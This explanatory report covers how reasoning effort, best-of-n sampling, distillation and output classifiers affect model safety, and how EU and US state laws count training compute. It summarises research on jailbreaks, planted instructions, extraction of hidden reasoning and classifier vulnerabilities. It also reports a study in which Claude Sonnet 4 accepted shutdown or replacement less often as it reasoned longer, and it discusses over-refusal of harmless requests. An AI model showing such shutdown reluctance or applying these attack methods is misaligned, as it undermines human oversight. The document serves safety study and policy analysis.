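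The trend reversed when the researchers also examined the reasoning text. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful or secret, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B kept planted instructions out of its reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20–40% across the models.

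The largest of these falls is the least worrying in practice. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change what the model does, so it matters little if the instruction appears only in the reasoning. But a leaked secret or a set of harmful directions is dangerous wherever it appears, so a company that displays the reasoning has to filter both the reasoning and the answer.

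Some risk remains even when the reasoning is hidden. In a public competition, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools while they reason can also do harm before they reach a final answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its token budget grew from 100 to 8,000. This evidence is preliminary because the model only wrote out the tool calls, but it suggests that a company should check each action when the model takes it.

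### Why some models benefit more

Even with hidden reasoning, extra compute did much less against altered images than against hostile text. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that attacks on a version of o1 with vision succeeded 46% of the time at the lowest level of compute and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest. They propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), under which extra compute helps more when the model's training data resembles the parts of the attacked input, since a model has to understand an input before it can apply a rule to it.

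The researchers tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a small model that reads images and text. The versions differed in how much they had been trained on attacked examples (adversarial training): not at all, lightly or heavily. An attacker altered an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The researchers added compute crudely, by repeating a defensive sentence in the prompt. The table shows the average number of steps a successful attack took.

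| Adversarial training | No defensive sentence | Sentence repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The already robust model gained the most. As the hypothesis predicts, the lightly trained model gained more, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2, when the attacker could make only smaller changes to the image.

A second experiment asked the models to reason before identifying 200 altered images. Accuracy rose from 62% to 73% for the model with heavy adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% for the one with light adversarial training, and from 38% to 44.5% for the one with none. The researchers count only the first two gains as statistically significant, but they used a strict threshold, and the third would be significant under the usual one. The difference between the models is therefore less clear here than in the table. Their largest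 reasoning model, with 20 billion parameters, gained little from longer reasoning until they made its image-processing part more robust.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and attacks on images, and repeating a sentence is not reasoning. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a developer can replace adversarial training with higher reasoning effort.

### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

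In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where models do worse as they reason more, even with no attacker. They varied reasoning in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural tests, they drew five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Three families of tasks measured ability:

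- **Counting with distractions.** The prompt mentions, say, an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics or code, and asks how many fruits there are. With added mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. With added code it fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved in the controlled test. In the natural test with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30%.
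- **Predicting students' grades.** Hours of study are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it examples of real students largely fixed this.
- **Logic puzzles with many constraints.** Longer answers were less accurate for all the models in the natural test, often because they kept testing possibilities and doubting sound deductions. The controlled results were mixed.

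The controlled tests are better evidence that reasoning itself does harm, since a model in the natural tests may write more because it is already confused.

A fourth family used existing questions about AI safety, including a set that asked whether the model would object to being shut down or replaced. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown or replacement fell from 60% to 47%. o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71–72%. Sonnet 4 tended to say it had no preferences about being shut down when it answered without extended reasoning. When it reasoned longer, it described a reluctance to stop, though it often doubted whether the feeling was real.

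These are answers to multiple-choice questions, so they do not show that Sonnet 4 would resist a shutdown. On most of the other safety questions, the trends were flat or noisy for all models. The result does show that tests with short reasoning and tests with long reasoning can give different results for the same model. Because o3 moved in the opposite direction, testers cannot correct for this by assuming more reasoning is always safer or always riskier.

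### Measurements by effort level in 2026

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into incomplete pieces, so that each request's purpose became clear only when the model combined them. In some tests they scattered the pieces through a long book. The table shows how often OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models avoided fulfilling the request.

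| Model and length of surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, none | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

In the smaller model, failures to recognise the combined request as harmful fell from 72.7% of responses at low effort to 13.0% at high effort. Cases where it gave a warning but helped anyway fell only from 20.3% to 10.0%. More reasoning therefore seems to help mainly because the model works out what the user wants. The study counted an answer as unsafe only if it got the highest harm score, so some of the "safe" answers may have given partial help.

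Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, which studied four open models, including gpt-oss-20b. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliance equally, was 76–88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

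Turning reasoning on left the usual response unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Where the response changed, no model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more with both, and gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Adding safety reminders to the reasoning had a similar drawback. One reminder reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%.

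The two studies can be reconciled. A model can often judge a request as soon as it has read it, so more reasoning adds little, but when the harm is spread across a long document, the model has to put the pieces together first. However, Fu and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests at each effort level, so some of the improvement could come from a general tendency to refuse more.

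Other results vary by model and by task. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that higher effort protected GPT models against one kind of jailbreak, but gave inconsistent or harmful results for several other leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested AI agents that control a body in a simulated environment in real time. For one model, Sol, the collision count was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at its higher setting. Each setting had only 36 episodes, so the rise from medium may be chance, but slow decisions are also an obvious disadvantage in real time.

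The results for honesty are more encouraging. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which telling the truth meant giving something up. Reasoning consistently made the models more honest, across sizes and several model families. The text of the reasoning often predicted the final choice poorly, so the arguments in it may not be what made the models more honest. Rephrasing the question or sampling again changed dishonest answers more easily than honest ones. The researchers suggest that generating more text tends to move a model back towards its honest default. If so, the benefit depends on training having made honesty the default.

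### Choosing how much reasoning to use

More reasoning is most likely to improve safety when the model has a clear rule and needs to work out whether the rule applies. Examples include a coding agent that must ignore instructions in downloaded files, and an assistant that reads long documents and may not realize what it is helping with at low effort. More reasoning is less likely to help when the request is plainly harmful, the policy is vague or the model cannot make sense of the input. In those cases, the developer needs to improve the policy or the training.

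The highest setting is not always the safest. For gpt-oss-120b, going from medium to high effort added 23 percentage points in long documents but only one when there was no surrounding text. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, likewise found that the best amount of reasoning depends on problem difficulty, and that long reasoning can be associated with abandoning a correct answer. A company could therefore set a minimum effort level for risky tasks and raise it for long or complicated inputs, rather than use the maximum everywhere.

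It would have to choose that minimum by testing its own model, counting needless refusals as well as harmful answers. If the model can use tools, the tests also have to cover what it does while reasoning, since a safe final answer cannot undo a payment or a deleted file.

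## What the methods cost, and when it pays to train the gain in

Longer reasoning, extra drafts and guided search all add computation to every request. Users may also wait longer, and many of the methods need a scorer.

| Method | Text the model writes | Delay | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | One answer | One answer | None |
| Best-of-n | n answers | Somewhat more than one answer | n |
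| Beam search | Several candidates for every step | One answer, plus a pause for scoring at every step | One per candidate per step |
| Draft, critique, revise | A draft, then a critique and a rewrite in each round | All of these in turn | None, unless the feedback comes from outside |
| Longer reasoning | The reasoning and the answer | Grows with the reasoning | None |

Best-of-n multiplies the generated text by n, but the delay grows much less because the server can write the answers at the same time. Geuter and colleagues timed soft best-of-n selection on each step of a solution. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a step took 0.57 seconds with four candidates and 0.94 seconds with sixteen. With a 14-billion-parameter model on older processors, it took 0.83 and 1.82 seconds. Four times as much text therefore took about 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. Generating candidates in parallel works best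 when the processor has spare capacity, because on a busy server the extra candidates compete with other users' requests.

Revision can't run in parallel, because each call needs the result of the one before. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and every draft, critique and rewrite is 500 tokens long. A single answer takes 10 seconds, while four rounds of revision take 90 because they need nine calls. Best-of-9 writes the same amount of text but might take 20 seconds, because it can write its answers in parallel.

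In best-of-n, a scorer a tenth of the model's size adds about a tenth to the computation. Geuter and colleagues used a scorer with 7 billion parameters, which took up a significant part of the running time. A smaller scorer would be faster, but smaller reward models are more prone to overoptimization.

Selecting block by block can generate less text than best-of-n, but it calls the scorer more often. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates per block as best-of-n uses for the whole answer. For a 1,000-token answer in 32-token blocks, six candidates per block require 192 scorer calls, compared with 60 for best-of-60. The saving in text isn't guaranteed, since blockwise selection did worse than best-of-n in Mudgal and colleagues' tests of helpfulness and harmlessness.

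### Cost grows faster than the gain

The inference compute for best-of-n grows in proportion to n, but the KL divergence from the reference model grows only with the logarithm of n. The table uses the standard formula for that divergence.

| Change in n | Extra answers per request | Extra KL divergence (nats) | Nats per extra answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 4 to 16 | 12 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
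| 16 to 64 | 48 | 1.34 | 0.028 |
| 64 to 256 | 192 | 1.37 | 0.007 |

KL divergence is only a rough proxy for the gain. With best-of-n, once n is large, each further nat of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many draws. A trained model uses the same compute per token however far training has moved it. A shift of 10 nats would take best-of-n about 60,000 draws per request, but a trained model needs only one.

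### A year of service

Suppose a company serves a model with 100 billion active parameters, and a typical answer is 1,000 tokens long. The service gets a billion queries a day. Ignoring scoring and the compute for reading prompts, the figures are:

| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2 × 100 billion × 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| One year at n = 1 | × 365 billion | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| One year at n = 16 | × 16 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

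Generating the fifteen drafts that the software discards for each query would take 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. That is roughly 120 times the compute needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Distilling best-of-n into the weights

The company can avoid most of this through distillation, which means training the model to write in one attempt the kind of answer that selection would have picked. In the simplest form, the developer draws 16 answers to each of a million prompts, keeps the best answer to each, and fine-tunes the model on those million answers.

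| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the answers | 16 × 1 million × 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | | 3.8 × 10²¹ |

After distillation, the model generates one answer per query instead of sixteen, which saves 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per query. The savings equal the compute used for distillation after about 1.3 million queries, which this service receives in under two minutes.

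The size of the model and the length of the answers cancel out of this calculation, since fine-tuning on an answer always costs as much as writing three. If P is the number of prompts used for distillation, then

break-even number of queries = P × (n + 3)/(n − 1)

With a million prompts, that is 2.3 million queries at n = 4 and close to one million when n is very large. The estimate leaves out failed attempts, staff and testing. But even if the developer needed a hundred attempts, the service would recover the compute in about three hours.

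Sessa and colleagues designed BOND to match the whole best-of-n distribution by minimising a weighted average of the two directions of KL divergence. Fine-tuning on the selected answers, they note, uses only the direction that penalises the model for missing anything best-of-n might return, which can make its answers too varied. The opposite direction penalises the model for writing things best-of-n would rarely return, which can make it collapse onto a few answers. In a summarisation test with n = 8, equal weights brought the model close to best-of-n in both directions.

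BOND can also reach a large n by repeatedly training the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from its latest version. Two rounds give best-of-4 of the original model, and ten give best-of-1,024. The training compute grows roughly with the number of rounds, and therefore with the logarithm of n.

The practical version, J-BOND, compares the model with an anchor, a copy whose weights follow the model's at a delay. For each prompt, the method takes these steps:

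1. The model writes one answer and the anchor writes two.
2. Training makes the better of the anchor's two answers more likely.
3. If the model's own answer scores below both of the anchor's, it gets a reward of −log 16. Otherwise it gets zero.
4. The anchor's weights move slightly towards the model's.

An answer of median quality scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2. This equals the log of the answer's quantile (0.5), and the log quantile is the reward that best-of-n implicitly maximises.

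On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1. The 7B version of Gemma 1.1 did better than Mistral 7B on safety and instruction following, although the two models differ in much more than this method.

Gui and colleagues train on the worst of the n answers as well as the best. Getting the worst answer takes no extra compute, since the software has already generated and scored all n. With n = 8, their model achieved a high win rate on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the length of its answers changed little. Other training methods changed the length more to reach a similar win rate.

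A company with many users has a strong financial reason to train alignment gains from inference into the model's weights. This also helps oversight, because a tester can then see the improvement in a single answer. If the weights are public, the improvement comes with the download, although further training could still remove it. Selection at inference makes more sense for a service with few queries or one whose scorer changes often.

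### What distillation loses

Best-of-n scores answers to the user's actual prompt, while a distilled model has learned only from scores on its training prompts. If a user writes in a language that those million prompts didn't include, the model may not have learned the better behaviour in that language, and no scorer will catch the mistake.

The developer also gives up some control by distilling, because distillation fixes n during training. With best-of-n, a service can raise n for a risky request. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single round of distillation can make the model no better than the original model with best-of-n.

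Distillation also copies the scorer's mistakes, and Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n still leads to overoptimization. Best-of-16 never makes an answer more than 16 times as likely as it was under the original model, but a model trained to approximate best-of-16 may exceed that limit on some prompts. A developer therefore has to test the distilled model itself rather than rely on tests of the best-of-n system it imitates.

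If distillation makes a model's answers too similar, there is less variety to select from later. A company that plans to keep generating several answers and selecting among them may do better to train the model for that purpose.

### Training a model to be selected from

Ordinary RLHF rewards a model for writing a good answer in one attempt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, show that this is not the best training for a model that will run with best-of-n. They prove that the developer can correct the mismatch by changing the reward and leaving the rest of RLHF as it is. Their practical method has three steps:

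1. For each training prompt, the software draws 100 answers from the reference model and scores them.
2. It replaces the score of each new answer with u, the share of those 100 answers that it beats.
3. It transforms u to suit the way the company will serve the model, and uses the result as the reward.

For best-of-4, a reward of e^(10u) was almost as good as the best transformation found. Improving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 13,900 to this reward, while improving it from the bottom to the median adds only 147. The model gains little from improving its poor drafts because selection would discard them anyway.

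The same approach can prepare a model for an attacker who draws n answers and keeps the most harmful one. The reward is then −e^(−10u), which is −1 for the worst answer, −0.37 at the 10th percentile and −0.007 at the median. Training concentrates on the worst answers because the attacker would use those.

This training raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summarisation, compared with the best existing methods. It raised the win rate for harmlessness by up to 5% against an attacker who keeps the worst of four answers. The judge was a larger reward model that matched human preferences about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

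Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, apply the idea to several ways of using repeated samples. If a model already solves a problem in half its attempts, raising this to 90% is almost worthless to a service that draws 100 answers and can recognise a correct one. They therefore multiply the usual training signal for each problem by

weight = N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

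Here N is the planned number of samples and p is the chance that one sample is correct. With N = 64, the weight is 0.72 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and almost zero for one it solves half the time.

They trained Mistral 7B on the MATH benchmark this way. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

| Training | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
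|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuning for N = 64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 67.6% |

The drop on a single sample is small compared with the margin of error, but models trained for N = 4 and N = 16 fell in between, which suggests the drop is real. The measure also assumes a scorer that always recognises a correct answer.

Planning to sample a model repeatedly can change how it should be pre-trained. In experiments with models below 1 billion parameters, Roberts and colleagues found that it favours smaller models trained on much more text than usual.

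After this kind of training, a single sample is no longer a good measure of how the product performs. A tester who ran the N = 64 model once per problem would conclude that it was worse than the ordinary model, although it does better with the 64 samples it was trained to use.

The error could be more serious for safety. Suppose training for best-of-16 raised the share of harmful drafts from 1% to 5%, because the scorer always caught them. Users would see almost none of these drafts. But if the company later removed the scorer to save money, the model would give harmful answers five times as often as it would have without that training. The mathematics results don't show that this happens, but they are a reason to test such a model both with and without its scorer.

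### What output classifiers cost

Many companies use a classifier to block harmful text, which takes far less computation than drawing several answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built for Claude. A language model generates training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token, so users can start reading straight away. Sharma and colleagues treated this as a requirement, along with little extra computation and few false alarms.

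The classifiers raised refusals of new jailbreak attempts from 14% to over 95%. They also increased inference compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues considered these increases practical. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added compute and refusals had limited the system's use, and described three successors.

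The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes coded language easier to recognise. The two-stage system checks everything with a small classifier and sends about 10% of traffic to a classifier three times as large. The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

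For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion FLOP per token, over 20,000 times as much.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
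| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The table gives compute as a share of what the earlier classifiers used, not of all inference compute. If those classifiers added 23.7% to inference compute, the production system would add about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's estimate, which *Exstill* gives as roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

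Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is more robust than the two-stage system, especially since the systems guarded different Claude models. The results do show that the production system uses roughly one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, with no sign of weaker protection.

Such a classifier adds about 1% to inference compute, far less than the 1,500% that best-of-16 adds. However, it can only block an answer, whereas selection can return a better one. Anthropic's classifiers also cover a narrow range of dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would not prevent flattery.

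Broader monitoring can take more compute. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI describes the compute required as significant.

### Cutting safety compute when demand is high

When demand exceeds its computing capacity, a company has to make some users wait, turn some away or use less compute on each request. Reducing n, the number of drafts per query, from 16 to 4 lets the same hardware generate answers for four times as many queries. The company has an incentive to cut safety compute first, because users notice slow service immediately but can't see how many drafts the software discarded, and rare harmful answers may take weeks to come to light.

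How much this matters depends on the size of the cut. In the earlier example with a perfect scorer, going from n = 16 to n = 4 would do almost no harm, but dropping selection altogether would raise the share of bad outputs about elevenfold. A company that has made several harmless cuts might wrongly expect the next one to be harmless too.

Other savings are less obvious. A company can lower the default reasoning effort, or raise the score at which a classifier that uses little compute passes a conversation to one that uses more. It can also let a check finish after the user has received the answer. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a model that checks content against a policy, this way to keep delays short. The company can still suspend an account after a late check, but it can't take back instructions the user has already read.

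A company can estimate in advance how far it can safely reduce n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses logged answers to estimate the quality of best-of-n at several values of n, without access to the model's probabilities. To allow for uncertainty in these estimates, one of its rules picks the n with the highest lower confidence bound on improvement over a single draw. The paper tests the method on synthetic data and school mathematics. For safety, the logs would have to contain enough rare failures to reveal a difference between values of n.

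Reducing the compute that safeguards use also weakens the incentive to cut them. Turning off best-of-16 frees about 94% of the compute used for writing answers, while turning off a classifier that adds 1% frees almost none. Distillation also helps, because an improvement in the weights remains no matter how busy the servers are.

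## Which laws count training compute, and what they count

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois use training compute, measured in FLOP, to determine which models they cover. But a popular service can use far more compute to answer its users than was used to train its model.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | August 2025 |
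| EU, model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | The same, plus model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| California | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework for large developers | January 2026 |
| New York | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

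### The EU thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these parts of the Act. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

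Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Developers have to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they have to track the total throughout the model's life, including after release.

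The Act defines a general-purpose model only in words, and the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP comes from the Commission. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ FLOP. However, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP.

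Under a third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The European Commission made the limit proportional because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. It expects few companies to reach the limit at present, and its *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below it.

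### The state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "frontier models", which are broad, adaptable models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so a company can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

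SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore doesn't seem to become a frontier developer.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model in almost the same words. New York's original version also required compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text follows California's definition and has no cost test. Illinois went further on enforcement than New York and California, becoming the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois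 Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Three states can in practice set a national standard because the largest developers offer the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these states already have. The standard applies to few models for now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

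Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had already required developers to report on models above 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A more recent federal order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but, according to Crowell & Moring, left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute figure.

### Why legislators chose training compute

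Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give four reasons for using training compute:

- **It tracks capability.** Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.
- **Developers can measure it early.** They can estimate it before training and know it before release, whereas a test of capability needs a trained model.
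- **Outsiders can check it.** They don't need access to the developer's proprietary information.
- **It tracks cost.** The rules therefore apply mainly to companies with a lot of money.

An outsider could check a developer's figure by calculating it in two ways. The first uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved

Suppose a developer used 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and achieved 40% of that peak. The first method gives 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second method counts 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. If the developer reports a model with 500 billion parameters, all active, and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two figures agree closely, and a cloud company's records could confirm the number of chips. This model would be above the EU's systemic-risk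 threshold but below the states' threshold.

Inference compute is much harder to use in this way. Before release, nobody knows how many requests a model will receive or how much reasoning customers will pay for.

Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now get some of their gains from reasoning at inference and from training data written by other models. DeepSeek, for example, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Better algorithms also reduce the training compute needed for each level of capability, so models just below a fixed threshold keep getting more capable.

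Even so, they recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP rather than lowering it. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators have limited capacity to assess them. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That is a reasonable use of it, but a regulator who wanted to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would need to lower the threshold over time.

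### What the totals include

Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, describes the EU compute total as covering work that developers do before deployment to make a model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which means using a model to write training data. The European Commission interprets the recital as a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and lists some exceptions. The state laws are much less detailed.

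| Use of compute | EU total for the 10²⁵ threshold | State totals |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing and scoring several answers for a user | Excluded | Excluded |
| Drawing answers to make private training data | Included, even for discarded answers | Unclear |
| Drawing answers to make training data that the developer publishes | Excluded | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning the model on the selected answers | Included | Included |
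| Training a separate reward model | Excluded | Unclear |
| Using the reward model to select training data | Not addressed directly | Unclear |

The Commission gives an example that closely resembles best-of-n. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

The exceptions can exclude most of the compute when a small model is trained on a large one's output. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, all written by the 500-billion-parameter model in the hardware example. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and generating its data takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The counted total is therefore about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which excludes the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model. If the developer publishes the data, the compute used to generate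 it is excluded too, which removes about 95% of the total.

### Best-of-n under each law

The service in the earlier example has a model with 100 billion active parameters and handles a billion queries a day. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% less than the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

If the company serves the model with best-of-16, generating the answers takes about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, around 120 times the EU threshold and 12 times the states' threshold. None of this compute counts under any of these laws, because it doesn't train the model.

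Now suppose the company distils best-of-16 into the weights, as in the earlier example, using 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to draw the answers and 6 × 10²⁰ to fine-tune the model on the best ones. If it keeps the data private, the EU total includes both amounts, even though the company discards 15 of every 16 answers. This adds 0.04% to the total, and the company could do it about 260 times before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP.

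The company might argue that none of this compute should count under the recital, because teaching a model to refuse more harmful requests doesn't enhance its capabilities. That argument is weak for the fine-tuning, because the guidelines include any compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. It is somewhat stronger for the sampling, but the guidelines make no exception for data meant to improve safety.

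SB 53 clearly counts the compute used for fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data. "Computing for" fine-tuning could include generating the data, or only the training itself. It is clearer that generating answers counts in reinforcement learning, since the model has to write them as part of training. The same improvement might therefore count differently depending on the training method. The New York and Illinois laws are ambiguous in the same way.

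The doubt makes no practical difference to a run this small, but it could matter for a developer near the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data. The law applies if both amounts count, because they total 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not if only the training run counts.

If the weights were public and a different company distilled the model, the one-third rule would apply. A third of the original training compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 800 times what the distillation takes. The gap is probably larger, because for models without systemic risk the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. That would exclude the sampling and make the limit 5,000 times the compute for the fine-tuning. The second company could make the model much more or much less willing to help with harmful requests without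 becoming its provider.

The rules are less clear if the original company saves the answers it generated for users and later trains on the best ones. The guidelines count compute used to generate private training data and make no exception for answers first written for users. But the recital refers to activities before deployment, which suggests that this compute shouldn't count.

Suppose the company does this with about nine hours of traffic, or 365 million queries. Generating those answers took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fine-tuning on the best ones takes 2.2 × 10²³. The model's total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP if generating the answers counts, just over the EU threshold, and 9.2 × 10²⁴ if it doesn't, just under. The difference is smaller than the 30% error the Commission allows in developers' estimates, so such a case would probably be hard to settle from the figures alone.

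### A proxy for capability

These thresholds are proxies for capability, not measures of alignment. The European Commission describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities.

The EU's procedure for contesting a classification makes the same distinction. A provider whose model is above 10²⁵ FLOP can present benchmark results to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. But the Commission doesn't accept safeguards, whether added or planned, as grounds for saying that a model poses no systemic risk. It treats them as part of how the provider manages the risk.

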